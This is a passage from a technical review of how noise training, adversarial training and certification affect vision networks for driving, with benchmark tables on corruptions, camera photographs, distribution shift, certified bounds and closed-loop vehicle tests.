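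The argument assumes that the boundary is nearly flat, and Ford and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper bounds.

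An adversarially trained digit classifier was an exception to the pattern. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 it had 78.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, and with pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels it had 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which makes it highly robust in the ℓ∞ norm but not to random noise. If it rounds at 0.5, no perturbation of up to 0.3 can turn a black pixel white, but Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of pixels across that threshold, or 37 of the 784 in a digit.

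A second result in the paper holds without any assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy copies, whereas certificates usually give a distance from the clean image.

A developer can use the inequality in reverse to certify performance under noise. If more than half of the noisy copies of a frame have no error within a distance of 0.1, the error rate at σ = 0.02 must be below one in 3.5 million. To test this condition, the developer could draw 20 noisy copies of a test frame and try to certify each at a radius of 0.1. If half or fewer of all possible copies could be certified at that radius, the chance of certifying all 20 would be at most one in a million. Lipschitz networks would suit this test because each certificate takes a single pass through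 the network. The result would cover only one frame and only Gaussian noise. For correlated noise, σ has to be the largest standard deviation along any direction, which gives a much weaker bound.

Training on noise can also improve adversarial robustness, as the link suggests, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues found almost no benefit from random changes of fixed size, while Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit from Gaussian noise. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that training on Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of adversarial errors in an artificial classification problem with practically unlimited training data. Limited data may partly explain the smaller gains elsewhere.

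Measuring accuracy in noise is also an easy way to check a new defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that relied on masked gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Results by type of corruption

The standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 digital corruptions at five severities each. Recent papers often report only averages, which can't show whether a network improved on noise but got worse on fog. In *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), for example, a new form of adversarial training beat the plain form by 0.57% on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities.

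*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) does test noise and blur separately. Despite the title, it appears to fine-tune on ordinary Gaussian noise or blur, not worst-case perturbations. Transformers tuned on noise improved on new noisy images but hardly changed on blurred ones, and those tuned on blur hardly changed on noisy ones. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same in both cases.

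The most detailed comparison with adversarial training is in an older paper, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), which compares several ways of training the same small network, a ResNet-18. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. The last column averages all 15 corruptions.

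| Training | Gaussian noise | Shot (photon) noise | Defocus blur | Motion blur | JPEG | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1 | 60.1 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 87.8 | 89.2 | 78.8 | 72.0 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 90.8 | 91.2 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 89.8 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 85.0 |
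| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 82.3 | 90.2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 79.4 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise by 36 points, without using any random noise in training. It helped a little with blur. Adding random noise to half the training images improved accuracy on noisy images even more, and lost less accuracy on fog and contrast. The comparison slightly favours noise training, since Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

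Average accuracy on corrupted images depends heavily on the perturbation budget used in training. It was highest with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual one. In the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%, while the standard 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. A network chosen for its rank on an adversarial leaderboard may therefore gain nothing on average under common corruptions. Confidence scores also became more reliable at the small budget, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images falling from 16.6% to 10.5%.

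Adding noise to every training image worked less well because the network adapted to one strength of noise. Its loss was lowest near the σ used in training and rose when the noise was weaker or stronger. Leaving half the images clean largely fixed this. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it penalises the worst point anywhere in the ball, including points close to the original image.

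The benefit of adversarial training nearly vanished on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, average accuracy under corruption was 47.5% with ordinary training, 48.4% with ℓ2 adversarial training and 55.2% when noise was added to half the training images. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each image, reached 59.3% when combined with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Kireev and colleagues also developed a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal features as well as the pixels, and adding it to AugMix raised accuracy to 61.1%. Adversarial training therefore seems more useful as a supplement to varied augmentation than as a replacement for it.

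### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies carry fine detail. Independent noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Blur also mostly changes fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues hypothesized that noise training and adversarial training make a network rely more on low frequencies, which helps with noise and blur but hurts with fog and low contrast.

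An ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one trained with noise were tested on CIFAR-10 images with one wave added at a time, always with the same ℓ2 norm. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two withstood high frequencies much better but did worse than the ordinary network at the very lowest. When noise was confined to a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the others. Filtering out high frequencies before images reached a network had a similar effect to the two training methods.

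Under this account, training a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog should raise its accuracy in fog. But when Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that photographs contain so much low-frequency information that a network can't easily learn to ignore it. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its design and dataset, so the pattern may differ between perception systems.

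Loss of contrast may explain part of the damage more simply. If a pedestrian is 40 levels darker than the road and fog reduces contrast to 15%, the difference falls to 6 levels, which a perturbation within the usual 8-level budget can erase. A network that withstands every such perturbation on both pictures therefore can't tell the pedestrian from an empty road. This fits the results of Kireev and colleagues, in which accuracy at low contrast fell at every step, from 76.4% to 44.0%, as the ℓ2 budget rose from 0 to 1. Loss of contrast would also explain why training on fog-like noise failed, since adding noise doesn't shrink the difference between an object and its background.

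The base network of a smoothed classifier usually trains on heavy noise, so it probably has the same weakness at low contrast. In tests by Ford and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of up to σ = 0.1 had 19% accuracy at the lowest contrast, compared with 86% for an ordinary network and 55% for an adversarially trained one.

More varied augmentation reduces the conflict. In tests by Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, improved accuracy on every corruption but one. They had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 86%, compared with 81% for adversarial training.

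### Tests with real cameras

Digital corruptions may not predict performance with a real camera. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation networks trained on clear street scenes against both digital corruptions and real photographs of bad weather and night. Across networks, average accuracy on the digital corruptions correlated well with accuracy on the real photographs (0.76). The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. It was 0.27 between digital brightness changes and real night scenes, where sensor noise is usually worst. They conclude that digital corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but that seems too generous for a developer worried about fog or darkness. The real photographs had no separate category for sensor noise.

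*Failure or Drift?* (2026) adds that the comparison is harder for systems that build a map and track their own position, because one bad frame can affect all later estimates.

Some benchmarks vary the camera settings. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures under six lighting conditions, with automatic exposure and with 27 manual settings. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the pictures were printed, while an earlier version of the benchmark showed them on a monitor, which provides its own light. A standard ResNet-50 classified 86.0% of the original files correctly but only 17.6% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. A version trained with AugMix and a similar method, DeepAugment, classified 36.2% of those photographs correctly. Exposure and lighting changed along with the noise, so noise alone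 doesn't account for these drops.

Changing the camera settings helped the standard network more than augmentation did. The Lens method takes a picture at each of several settings and keeps the picture the network is most confident about. With all 27 settings, it raised the two networks' accuracy to 43.3% and 65.1%, but it took 2.4 seconds per scene, which is too slow for traffic. A faster version takes 0.16 seconds, or about five frames of video, but on a smaller network its accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 34.6% for the full version.

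*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) used the earlier benchmark, ImageNet-ES, to test whether gains on digital corruptions carry over to real photographs, comparing several ways of fine-tuning a ResNet-50. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to basic augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered accuracy on the camera images from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half the training images with real photographs, with neither kind of digital augmentation, gave 55.8% on the camera images.

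The same paper contains evidence in the other direction. A published ResNet-50 trained with both augmentations scored 61.4% across the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the standard ResNet-50. It had also trained on a larger dataset, so the augmentations may not account for the whole gain. The fine-tuning experiment isolates their effect better but used very few distinct images. Neither of the two camera benchmarks tested an adversarially trained network, so the advantage of such networks under real sensor noise is still inferred from results with digital noise.

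Leading adversarially trained networks use millions of generated images, which could make noise a bigger problem for them. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared networks trained on real photographs with networks trained on generated images. Under simulated photon noise, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 56.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs, and from 42.9% to 5.1% for one trained on generated images. The paper attributes the difference to noise that real photographs already contain and generated images lack. None of the networks compared had adversarial training, which might make up for the missing noise.

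Developers who know their camera can train on its noise. Mild noise lowers accuracy only slightly when a network has trained on it. The CIFAR-10 networks of Ford and colleagues had 94.8% accuracy when trained and tested at σ = 0.025, and 96.0% with almost no noise. *Rawgment* adds noise to raw data before the image processor runs, to reproduce the correlations in a real camera's noise, and allows for the noise already in each photograph. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) built a detailed noise model to train a denoiser for raw images and also tested it on object detection in the dark. Noise is only part of the difficulty at night. In the raw-image benchmark of *RAW-Adapter* (2025), low light combined with lens flare hurt detection and segmentation more than any other lighting condition.

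## Whether robustness carries over to distribution shift

Driving at night or in an unfamiliar town changes camera images far more than sensor noise does. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured the effect in a driving simulator, using networks that turn camera images directly into steering and throttle. Switching from rural to urban roads and switching from day to night each lowered performance by about 31%, while moderate rain lowered it by about 7%. None of these networks had adversarial training. Such training might make a network more accurate than an ordinary one on shifted images, or it might only keep the network resistant to attack when conditions change.

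### Accuracy on new photographs

Networks that do well on their original test set usually also do well on new photographs, so a simple comparison can mistake accuracy for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and separated the two. Among the 78 ordinarily trained networks, accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of it. If β(a) is the accuracy this trend predicts on new images for a network with original accuracy a, two measures follow:

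$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big),\qquad \tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f).$$

Effective robustness, ρ, is how much more accurate a network is on shifted data than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on the original test set. Relative robustness, τ, is the change in a network's accuracy on shifted data after robust training. Suppose robust training lowers a network's accuracy from 76% to 64% on the original test set and from 64% to 54% on new photographs. If ordinary networks with 64% accuracy on the original test set typically get 50% of the new photographs right, the trained network's effective robustness is +4 points. Its relative robustness is −10 points, so a developer who cares only about accuracy should keep the ordinary network.

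On new photographs, most robust training methods gave no effective robustness. The main exception was training on much more data, which put the best networks 1 to 2 points above the trend, though one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. Broad training data also seemed to help in Mallak and Maalouf's simulator, where features from encoders pre-trained on very large image collections raised average success in unfamiliar conditions from 57% to between 84% and 89%.

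Adversarial training looked better on video by one of two measures. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on one frame of a clip with accuracy on the worst of its neighbouring frames, which a person would find almost identical. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another, meaning their accuracy on the worst frames was that much higher than their accuracy on single frames would predict. But for ResNet-50 networks the average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, meaning they got fewer of the worst frames right than the ordinary network did. Robust ImageNet classifiers have become more accurate since 2020, so newer ones may do better in this comparison.

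### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

A network may rely on spurious features, cues such as the background that accompany a class in the training images but don't define it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can increase this reliance. For a linear model with weights θ, input X and true value Y, the worst squared error under attack is

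$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\theta\cdot(X+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|Y-\theta\cdot X|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2 .$$

Here ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights for an ℓ2 budget, and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget. Adversarial training favours weights with a small ‖θ‖_q.

Suppose a pedestrian detector can use two features, a person's outline and the stripes of a zebra crossing. In the training images, both equal +1 when a pedestrian is present and −1 otherwise. One network gives the outline a weight of 1, and another gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Both produce the same scores on these images, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the first network's score by ε and the second's by only 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favors the second network. When a pedestrian steps out where there is no crossing, the outline is +1 and the stripes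 are −1, so the second network's score is zero, which doesn't indicate whether a pedestrian is present.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by ε at once, so using the stripes gives no advantage. Using them helps against the attacker if they are a stronger signal, say +2 or −2. A network that uses only the stripes, with a weight of 0.5, then loses just 0.5ε under attack, but it misses every pedestrian away from a crossing.

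Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained with the ℓ2 norm and ten with ℓ∞. One test replaced an object's background with one from the same class or from a random class. Accuracy was lower with the random background, by 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one trained with a large ℓ2 budget. This gap was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In a second test, which pasted land and water birds onto the wrong kind of background, the gap was larger in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks. Five or six out of ten is about what chance would give, so the evidence that ℓ∞ training widens the gap is weak, although the gaps did tend to grow with the budget.

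The same networks also lost more accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They had no such extra loss on ImageNet images with common corruptions. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the extra loss to ObjectNet's unfamiliar backgrounds, but its photographs also show objects from unusual angles, which could account for part of the loss.

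Wang, Pan and Wang's theoretical paper *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) suggests that the harm isn't inevitable. They studied linear classifiers with one reliable feature and one spurious one. They trained a classifier, perturbed the training data against it, and trained a second classifier on the result. When the spurious feature was easier to learn and nearly always matched the label, perturbations in either norm made the second classifier less accurate on balanced test data. ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate or the reliable feature was easier to learn. This fits the mixed ℓ∞ results on ImageNet. But the experiments used only synthetic data, and the main analysis used a perturbation budget of one hundredth of a standard deviation, so they don't show that a road-scene network would benefit.

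Adversarial training clearly helped in one case involving biomedical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, first showed that ordinary networks use fine patterns that tiny perturbations can reverse. They perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a specialist, the images would look mislabelled. A new network trained on them still reached 59% accuracy on unmodified tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, so it must have learned from the fine patterns.

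Mouton and colleagues then used TRADES to discourage reliance on such patterns. On the tissue images, clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, but accuracy under artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and compression rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. On retinal scans, clean accuracy fell by 10 points and accuracy on corrupted images rose by 33. Accuracy on corrupted images improved on four of the five datasets, but not on chest X-rays for pneumonia. They acknowledge that training on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap. That seems likely, since Kireev and colleagues found that adding random noise to half the training images beat adversarial training in their corruption tests.

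These results are compatible if the effect of adversarial training depends on the kind of shift. Corruptions damage fine patterns, which an adversarially trained network has learned to ignore, but leave objects in their usual surroundings. Unfamiliar surroundings remove background cues, on which such a network may rely more than a standard one. If so, adversarial training would help a car's perception network cope with a slightly dirty lens but make it worse at detecting a pedestrian on a motorway. None of these experiments tested that prediction on a driving network.

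Background cues can also inflate robustness scores. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint matched the class more reliably, as long as the test images had the same tint. A network's robust accuracy on familiar images may therefore depend partly on cues that disappear under distribution shift.

### Resistance to attack after a shift

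Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 robust models on shifted images. The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, comprising 15 common corruptions and four alternative image collections for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also includes six attacks that differ from those used in training. The table gives percentages for six CIFAR-10 models trained for the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column averages the results of those six attacks on unshifted images.

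| Model or method | Clean | Clean, shifted | Robust | Robust, shifted | Robust, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Blend of robust and ordinary networks | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
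| Single-step training | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

The most robust model keeps 82% of its clean accuracy after a shift but only 63% of its robust accuracy. It loses 26 points of robust accuracy, compared with 18 for single-step training, a pattern Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. That seems a little harsh, because single-step training keeps an even smaller share of its robust accuracy, 58%. Between these two models, robust accuracy on shifted images rises by about 7 points for every 10-point increase on familiar images.

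For most shifts, robust accuracy after the shift is very close to a linear function of robust accuracy before it. Extending that line to 100% robust accuracy on unshifted images gives a ceiling of 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. Fog is especially hard. On ImageNet, a gain of 10 points on unshifted images brings only about 1 point in fog. These ceilings are long extrapolations, and the ImageNet figure is low partly because one of its four alternative datasets contains only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Still, the trend holds across hundreds of models and many training methods, so further progress of the same kind probably won't be enough to achieve high robust accuracy under shift.

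A developer can't rely on the trend for an individual model. Gaussian noise lowered robust accuracy by an average of 9 points, but by 46 for HAT, a variant of adversarial training. Models trained with AutoAugment and similar methods had the same problem to a lesser degree. Most of the models that depart from the trend are also among the best performers, so a developer would be likely to choose them.

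Robustness in one norm predicts robustness to larger budgets and to other norms fairly well. It hardly predicts robustness to attacks that shift pixels sideways or measure perturbation size with a model of human perception. Some training methods do much better on unfamiliar attacks than the trend predicts. Hypersphere embedding ranks 70th on familiar images and attacks but third when results on shifted images and unfamiliar attacks are averaged.

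High accuracy on shifted images doesn't make a model resistant to attack. CARD-Deck, a leading method for common corruptions, classified 83.5% of the shifted images correctly without an attack but 0.5% under attack. Among adversarially trained models, extra training data and newer network designs, especially vision transformers, improved robustness under distribution shift.

Developers may be able to estimate how much robustness a model loses under distribution shift without labelling new images. Li and colleagues attacked pairs of robust models and found that how often a pair agreed on familiar images closely predicted how often it agreed on shifted ones. Earlier work used this kind of agreement to predict ordinary accuracy from unlabelled images, and it seems to work for robust accuracy too. Li and colleagues tested only two shifts, one of them artificial noise.

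### What a certificate proves about a new image

A certificate guarantees that small perturbations will not change a classifier's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If a smoothed classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of an image of a white lorry against a bright sky as "sky", the certificate guarantees that it will still label the image "sky" under small perturbations.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which a network is both correct and certified, so it depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network is correct and certified on every daytime frame and on no night-time frame. If night-time frames make up 10% of the test set and 20% of the frames in use, certified accuracy is 90% on the test set but 80% in use.

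The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. "The network is correct and certified" is one such event, so certified accuracy can fall by at most this distance. In the example, the distance is 0.1 and certified accuracy falls by the full amount. But the bound is often useless for images. If a smudge on the lens marks every frame in deployment and no frame in the test set, the distance is 1, and the bound allows certified accuracy to fall to zero even if the smudge is harmless.

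Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested smoothed classifiers by corrupting test images and computing certificates around the corrupted versions. The table shows the average certified ℓ2 radius, with wrong answers counted as zero. The low-frequency group contains fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast changes, and the high-frequency one is mostly noise.

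| Training of the base network | Dataset | Unmodified | High frequency | Middle | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Noise and consistency penalty | CIFAR-10 | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| FourierMix | CIFAR-10 | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| Noise and consistency penalty | ImageNet | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
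| FourierMix | ImageNet | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

On ImageNet, low-frequency corruptions reduced the average certified radius by about three-quarters for a network trained on Gaussian noise. This matches the poor accuracy of such networks in fog and at low contrast. The average radius doesn't separate the drop caused by wrong answers from the drop caused by closer votes. Either way, certified accuracy measured on clear images would greatly overstate what the network can guarantee in fog.

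As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose FourierMix, which randomly changes the strength and position of the waves that make up each training image and penalizes inconsistent predictions. A simpler consistency penalty alone produced most of the improvement. On ImageNet, the low-frequency figure was 0.220 with that penalty and only rose to 0.239 with FourierMix.

### Certifying accuracy under a bounded shift

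Another kind of certificate covers a network's overall accuracy instead of its answer on one image. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance ε, the smallest average change per image that turns one distribution into the other. Some images can change a lot if others change little. Before classifying an image, their system applies one random transformation, such as a colour change with Gaussian strength σ. Accuracy can then fall by at most

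$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The random transformation deals with the smudge problem because two slightly different images produce overlapping distributions of transformed copies. The formula is the total variation distance between two of these distributions whose centres are ε apart. For colour, a shift of one unit doubles a channel's intensity. With σ = 0.8, an average shift of 0.2 can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The system needs only one pass through the network per image, and certifying a CIFAR-10 model with 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

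The guarantee assumes that labels stay the same and that the chosen transformation accounts for the whole shift. If recolouring the original images cannot produce the images seen in deployment, the distance is infinite. Measuring distance in pixel values avoids this but makes the bound weak for large images. Raising every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one level out of 255 moves it by 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and with σ = 0.25 the formula then allows accuracy to fall by more than 99 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

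Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need no random transformation and treat the network as a black box. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance ρ, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no images in common. For a network with error rate e, their theorem limits the error rate after the shift to

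$$e+2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\,e(1-e)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e).$$

With an original error rate of e = 10%, the bound on the error rate after the shift is 20% at ρ = 0.1 and 46% at ρ = 0.3. Doubling the share of night-time frames from 10% to 20% is a shift of almost exactly ρ = 0.1. The error rate of a network that fails on every night-time frame and no others would then rise from 10% to 20%, so the bound is as tight as it can be.

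The theorem applies to any bounded score, so a developer could bound certified accuracy by counting uncertified images as errors. For example, a certified accuracy of 64% could fall to 50% at ρ = 0.1. The method suits changes in how often known conditions occur. The Wasserstein certificate is more suitable when the images themselves look different. The Hellinger bound also gives no useful guarantee for the smudged lens, because the distance is again 1.

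With both certificates, the developer has to decide how large a shift to allow for. This is difficult because the distance can't be measured directly from a finite set of images. Weber and colleagues point out that any continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance from a finite sample. A developer can therefore record thousands of frames in a new town and still have no reliable value of ρ to put into the formula.

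Another option is to learn the shift from examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) verified handwritten-digit classifiers against a generative model of shear, a sideways slant. An ordinarily trained network had 97.9% accuracy on unmodified digits. Of 500 digits that this network classified correctly, the verifier certified 62.4% at the larger of two shift sizes. The certified share was 86.6% for a network trained with knowledge of the shift. Two other networks had similar accuracy under the shift, but verification showed that one was much less robust, so accuracy on shifted samples can be a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. As with the imitation network in the wildfire detector, the proof covers only the images that the generative model can produce.

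## From the network to the vehicle

Most of the tests so far score a network on recorded images. In a moving vehicle, each output changes the steering or braking, which changes what the camera records next. Engineers call a test with this feedback closed loop and a test on recordings open loop. Feedback can cancel a network's errors or amplify them, so a vehicle may drive safely with a network that makes many mistakes and crash with one that scored nearly perfectly on recordings.

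### How control cancels or amplifies errors

Suppose a car is e metres to the right of its lane centre, a network estimates that offset with an error b, and in each frame the controller removes a tenth of the estimated offset. The next offset is

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-0.1\,(e_t+b_t).$$

If b varies randomly from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the errors mostly cancel and the car wanders by about 5 cm. If b is 20 cm in every frame, the car settles 20 cm from the centre. An open-loop test gives the same root-mean-square error in both cases.

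An error that depends on the offset can be much worse. If b = −1.2e, the network places the car on the wrong side of the centre, the controller steers further out, and the offset grows by 2% per frame, doubling about every 35 frames. Recordings of careful human drivers contain few frames from near the edge of the road, so an open-loop test may miss this error. *LaWanle* (2026) describes the same problem in imitation-learning models, whose errors compound once the car leaves the states the human drove through. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), three driving models had almost the same error on recorded scenes, but only one was traced in closed loop, and its error grew much larger as it predicted further ahead.

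Time can absorb errors. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use a standard formula for a comfortable stop, where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road:

$$\text{stopping distance}=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}.$$

At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. If a stop sign comes into view at 60 metres, the network can miss it for about 2.5 seconds, or 76 frames, on the dry road and the car can still stop in time. On the wet road, it can miss only about 20 frames. In the experiments, fog and a low sun reduced detection most. Detection was also worse at longer distances, and a car on a wet road must detect the sign from farther away.

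Tracking absorbs errors too, because a tracker keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks aimed only at the detector need a success rate of over 98% to affect the tracks. An attack designed to fool the tracker succeeded nearly every time after altering three frames on average, while attacks on detection alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), attacks can cause over 70% misdetection without affecting a full driving system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) measures attacks by outcomes such as collision rates. It also proposes an attack that accounts for the rest of the system, so developers can't count on tracking and planning to stop an informed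 attacker.

### Which open-loop scores predict driving

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for driving models on recordings (open loop) and in a simulator (closed loop). Of seven models, the one whose planned path was closest to the human driver's had the second-lowest driving score in the simulator. A newer open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as the simulator did (rank correlation 0.90). Its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored above 97% on it. Eight models are a small sample, but the result suggests that how well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends heavily on what it measures.

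The wrong test can also mislead a developer who is training for robustness. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two planners on adversarial traffic scenes. Training on scenes optimised against the planner itself cut closed-loop collisions from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other. Training on adversarial scenes aimed at neither planner gave the second one its best collision rate in an open-loop adversarial test, but its closed-loop rate was 38.8%, slightly worse than with no extra training. The attacks altered the traffic scene rather than pixel values, so the results are encouraging for adversarial training in general but aren't evidence about small image perturbations.

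### Seventy-two perturbations in a moving car

The most direct evidence comes from Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They applied 41 camera and 31 LiDAR perturbations, including noise, blur, weather and missing data, in three settings. They perturbed recordings offline, and replayed recordings on the car's own computers to check which perturbations run fast enough for live use. They also altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself at 20 km/h along a street with curves and parked cars.

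The camera system is a small network with eight main layers that turns each image directly into a steering command. The LiDAR system finds obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network, and then plans a path around them. The LiDAR results therefore show how detection errors affect the vehicle, but they don't measure the robustness of a network.

The table shows some of the mismatches. The offline figure for camera perturbations is the mean squared change in steering, and for LiDAR perturbations it is the share of the original detections that remained. Both are averaged over severity levels, five for the camera and three for the LiDAR.

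| Sensor | Perturbation | Offline result | Result in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Completed at the highest severity |
| Camera | High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at the highest severity |
| Camera | JPEG compression | 0.35 | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
| Camera | Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at the highest severity |
| Camera | Sun glare | 1.27 | Understeered at the three highest severities |
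| LiDAR | Points removed at random | 74% | Completed at the highest severity |
| LiDAR | Whole beams removed | 75% | Collisions at the two highest severities |
| LiDAR | Impulse noise | 96% | Failed at all three severities |

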